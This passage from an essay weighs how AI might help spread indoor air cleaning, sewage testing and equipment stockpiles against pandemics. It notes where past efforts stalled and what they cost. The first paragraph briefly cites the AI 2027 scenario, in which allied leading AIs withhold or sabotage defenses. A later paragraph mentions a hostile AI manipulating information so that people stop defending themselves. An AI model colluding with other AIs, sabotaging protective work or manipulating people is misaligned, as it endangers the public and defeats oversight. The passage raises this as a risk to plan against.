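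AI could plausibly remove some obstacles that schools faced, such as the shortage of contractors and the 18-month wait for ventilation equipment. Owners would still have to agree to the equipment, accept its noise and pay for its electricity. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* raises the more basic problem that the best AIs in the AI 2027 scenario are allied, so they could withhold the defenses or build poor ones. Buterin's argument depends on there being several independent AI systems of similar strength, which is why he warns against letting any one developer get far ahead.

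Everyday benefits may be the best argument for cleaner indoor air, because they do not depend on a future attack. Intercept estimates that respiratory infections reduce workplace productivity by 1% to 1.5% in an ordinary year, a loss of $600 to $900 for an employee who costs $60,000 a year. In a 1,000-square-foot office with five people and ordinary ventilation, one portable air cleaner would remove about three-quarters of the airborne virus that ventilation leaves behind. It would cost about $140 a year including filters, or $28 a person, and would pay for itself if it prevented a twentieth of the lost work.

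Employers may be showing little demand despite the estimated returns because they doubt that cleaner offices reduce infections, which is reasonable given the trials so far. Others may rent their offices and assume that the landlord is responsible for the air. Intercept's trials could settle whether cleaner offices reduce infections. A positive result would make employers more likely to buy air-cleaning equipment voluntarily, though schools would still need public money.

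### Where the old obstacles remain

Each of the post-pandemic efforts stalled at a point that at least one of the AI plans has to get past.

| Effort | Where it stalled | What the AI plans need |
|---|---|---|
| School air cleaning | Upkeep after one-time money | Filters that keep running in most buildings |
| Standard 241 and Belgium's law | Binding duties on owners | Rules that require clean air in crowded places |
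| Far-UVC lamps | Proof of fewer infections | Evidence that persuades ordinary buyers |
| US sewage testing | A regular budget line | Stable agencies that can use AI tools |
| England's first sewage program | Political interest after the emergency | Pilots that governments make permanent |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Public money and a procedure for alarms | Detection of unknown viruses that leads to action |

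Ransohoff and her co-authors recognize some of these problems. They say that truly widespread air cleaning will come from policies that require it in places with high transmission, and they note that only about 40% of US commercial buildings have fire sprinklers. Their target for air cleaning is more than 50% of the spaces that matter, so they hope for wider adoption than sprinklers have reached after more than a century of insurance incentives, building codes and visible disasters.

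Zaremba uses fire and electricity as models for AI resilience, and credits building codes, testing laboratories and public investment with making both safer. These examples show that societies can build protection in layers and maintain it. But Zaremba says that resilience took millennia to develop for fire and decades for electricity, whereas AI is advancing over years. The examples are therefore better evidence that protection is possible than that it will be ready in time.

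One of Buterin's conditions for successful defense is that a hostile AI must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves. But defenses can also lapse without such manipulation. After COVID-19, ordinary changes in priorities led England to close a working sewage surveillance program and Munich to lose track of thousands of air cleaners.

### Equipment held in reserve

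Governments could avoid some of these obstacles by stockpiling equipment for emergencies. This would move part of the job from millions of owners to a few agencies, and it would spare people the noise and electricity costs that make them switch equipment off in normal times.

Respirators are the simplest case. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on countering catastrophic biological risks, proposes stockpiling 40 million of them at $50 each, so that essential workers could keep power, water and hospitals running while others stayed at home. The stockpile would cost $2 billion. At $10 each, it would cost $400 million, less than Intercept has raised. The essay discusses respirators with a protection factor of 100, meaning the wearer inhales a hundredth of the particles in the air. To give the same protection by cleaning the air, the example classroom would have to go from five air changes an hour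 to 500.

Respirators are an active defense, but a government would only have to train the workers who need them. Governments can also stockpile air cleaners. Putting two extra portable units in each of the roughly two million US public school classrooms would cost about $1.2 billion and bring rooms that already meet the CDC's target up to Standard 241. Classrooms with worse ventilation would need more units. Munich's first deliveries came about two months after its council vote, so a city that already owned the units could probably install them faster.

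Far-UVC lamps fit the reserve model less easily. They work best when someone plans their placement in a room, so a government would probably need to install them beforehand and inspect them for years. The readiness plans in Standard 241 are a cheaper intermediate step, because building owners can write them before buying all the equipment.

Sewage testing cannot be held in reserve in the same way, because laboratories need earlier readings for comparison and testing must already be running to detect the start of an emergency. A strategy built on reserves would therefore still need a permanent budget for detection, even if it spent almost nothing on cleaning air between pandemics.

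Stockpiles, like other preventive measures, have trouble keeping political support. The US national stockpile distributed tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Filters and masks deteriorate, storage costs money, and an unused stockpile is an easy target for budget cuts. But getting a legislature to approve one purchase and a modest annual budget for storage and replacement is far easier than persuading every building owner to run an air cleaner for decades.
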